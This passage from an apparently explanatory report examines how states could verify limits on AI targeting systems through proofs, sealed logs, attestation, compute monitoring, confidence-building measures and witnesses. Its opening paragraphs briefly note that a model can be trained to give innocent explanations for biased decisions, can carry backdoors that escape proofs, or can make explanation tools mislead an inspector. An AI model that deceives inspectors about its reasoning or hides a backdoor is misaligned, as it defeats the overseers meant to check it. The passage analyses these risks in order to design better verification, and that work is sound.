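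Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that someone can train a model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions, and that preventing this would require a proof of how the owner trained it. Such proofs are improving. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. But such a proof would exclude the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe only if it also covered the random numbers used in training.

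ExpProof would still be useful to an inspector because it prevents the host from drawing highlights on the trucks and calling them an explanation. However, the host can still build a model for which LIME highlights the trucks.

### Monitoring computing power

The most detailed proposals for verifying international agreements on AI concern large-scale development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips and proposes several independent layers of checks, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, discusses two approaches to verifiable confidential computing, which would let outsiders confirm that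 a computer followed a rule without seeing its secret data.

These methods depend on the scale of training. Training a leading model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, and the buildings and power lines are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, measure how much computing they did, and compare the total with what the state had declared.

Using a finished model for targeting takes far less computation than training it. Since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, the model needs about two seconds to process a file of 4,096 tokens. One processor could work through 1,000 target files in a little over half an hour. An inspector who measured the output of a data centre with thousands of chips would not notice that work. Image models on drones need even less computation.

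Nuclear safeguards give another reason for caution. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes an early safeguards system that focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved were abandoned or discovered before they produced a bomb. A secret targeting server would leave much less time for discovery because it could be useful the day it was switched on.

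Mittelsteadt suggests a simpler check for weapons: opening them and looking for AI chips. If the part that fires the weapon has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a first pass, because small drones may be able to run AI on ordinary processors. The check also can't show compliance when a system is allowed to use AI as long as a person approves the target.

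Monitoring computing power helps foreign inspectors find out whether a state is training a very large model. The Baker and Harack proposals are still relevant to military AI mainly because some of the tools they use, such as attestation, work at any scale.

### Confidence-building measures and witnesses

States can also reduce suspicion without verifying a limit. Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends regular talks with allies and competitors about how armed forces might use AI and how to reduce the risks for both sides. In targeting, two states might exchange their rules for reviewing recommendations, describe how they test software, or set up a channel for asking urgent questions after a strange incident.

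War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes a similar case for agreements to warn of new capabilities. Such agreements are weaker than a cap, since both sides can keep developing AI, but they make surprises less damaging. According to the article, they are most plausible when neither side can be sure that a technological lead will last.

Such measures prove very little by themselves, since a government can publish a five-minute minimum for reviewing targets and ignore it. But a specific public statement gives others something to check. If the government later opens a sealed log that shows an approval after 20 seconds, others can see that it broke its own rule. The same log would not show a breach if the government had promised only "appropriate human judgement".

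Some of the best evidence may come from people who work with these systems. The public learned about the reported twenty-second checks of Lavender's recommendations from officers. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to make soldiers and citizens responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them. They also want an independent group to monitor compliance, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for those weapons.

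Witnesses can also describe what a log does not record, such as whether a commander punished officers for refusing targets. They may be wrong or have a grievance, but a sealed log could confirm or refute their claims about times and approvals.

### Small models on weapons and classified networks

The commercial tools for proving and attesting AI outputs were mostly developed for data centres with good network connections and recent chips. But an army may run its models on a drone that doesn't return, or on a classified network with no link to the outside world.

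| Method | On a small weapon | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Works, but field conditions vary more | Works for reviewers with clearance |
| Sealed logs | Must leave the weapon before it is destroyed | Works, because only the hash has to leave |
| Attestation | Only if the processor has a protected key | Works during a visit, on suitable chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Possible afterwards, if the inputs survive | Technically possible, but moving the proofs out is a risk |
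| Monitoring computing power | Too little computing to notice | Too little computing to notice |
| Confidence-building measures | Work, with little proof | Work, with little proof |

Sealed logs suit a classified network well because a clerk could copy a 64-character hash onto paper and hand it to an inspector. A Sable proof, however, is a file of more than 100 MiB that looks like random data, and a security officer would reasonably worry that someone had hidden stolen documents in it.

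Image models on drones are usually much smaller than the language models for which researchers have already produced proofs, so model size is not the main difficulty. A computer at headquarters could produce a proof after the flight, using the images that the drone recorded. But if the drone explodes on its target, those images are lost unless it transmitted them first, and jamming may have prevented that. Drones that have lost contact therefore leave the least evidence, even though they operate most independently.

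Commercial tools may also be too weak for this use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about AI verification and thinks some things can be verified today, but it would be surprised if industry alone reached the level of security that states demand in arms control. Companies design their products for customers who distrust a supplier, not for governments that expect a hostile intelligence service to attack the equipment.

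Armed forces would have to add the missing parts themselves. A recorder, a protected key or a checkpoint is much easier to put into a new system than into one already in service, so Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce such features gradually, as they build new systems.
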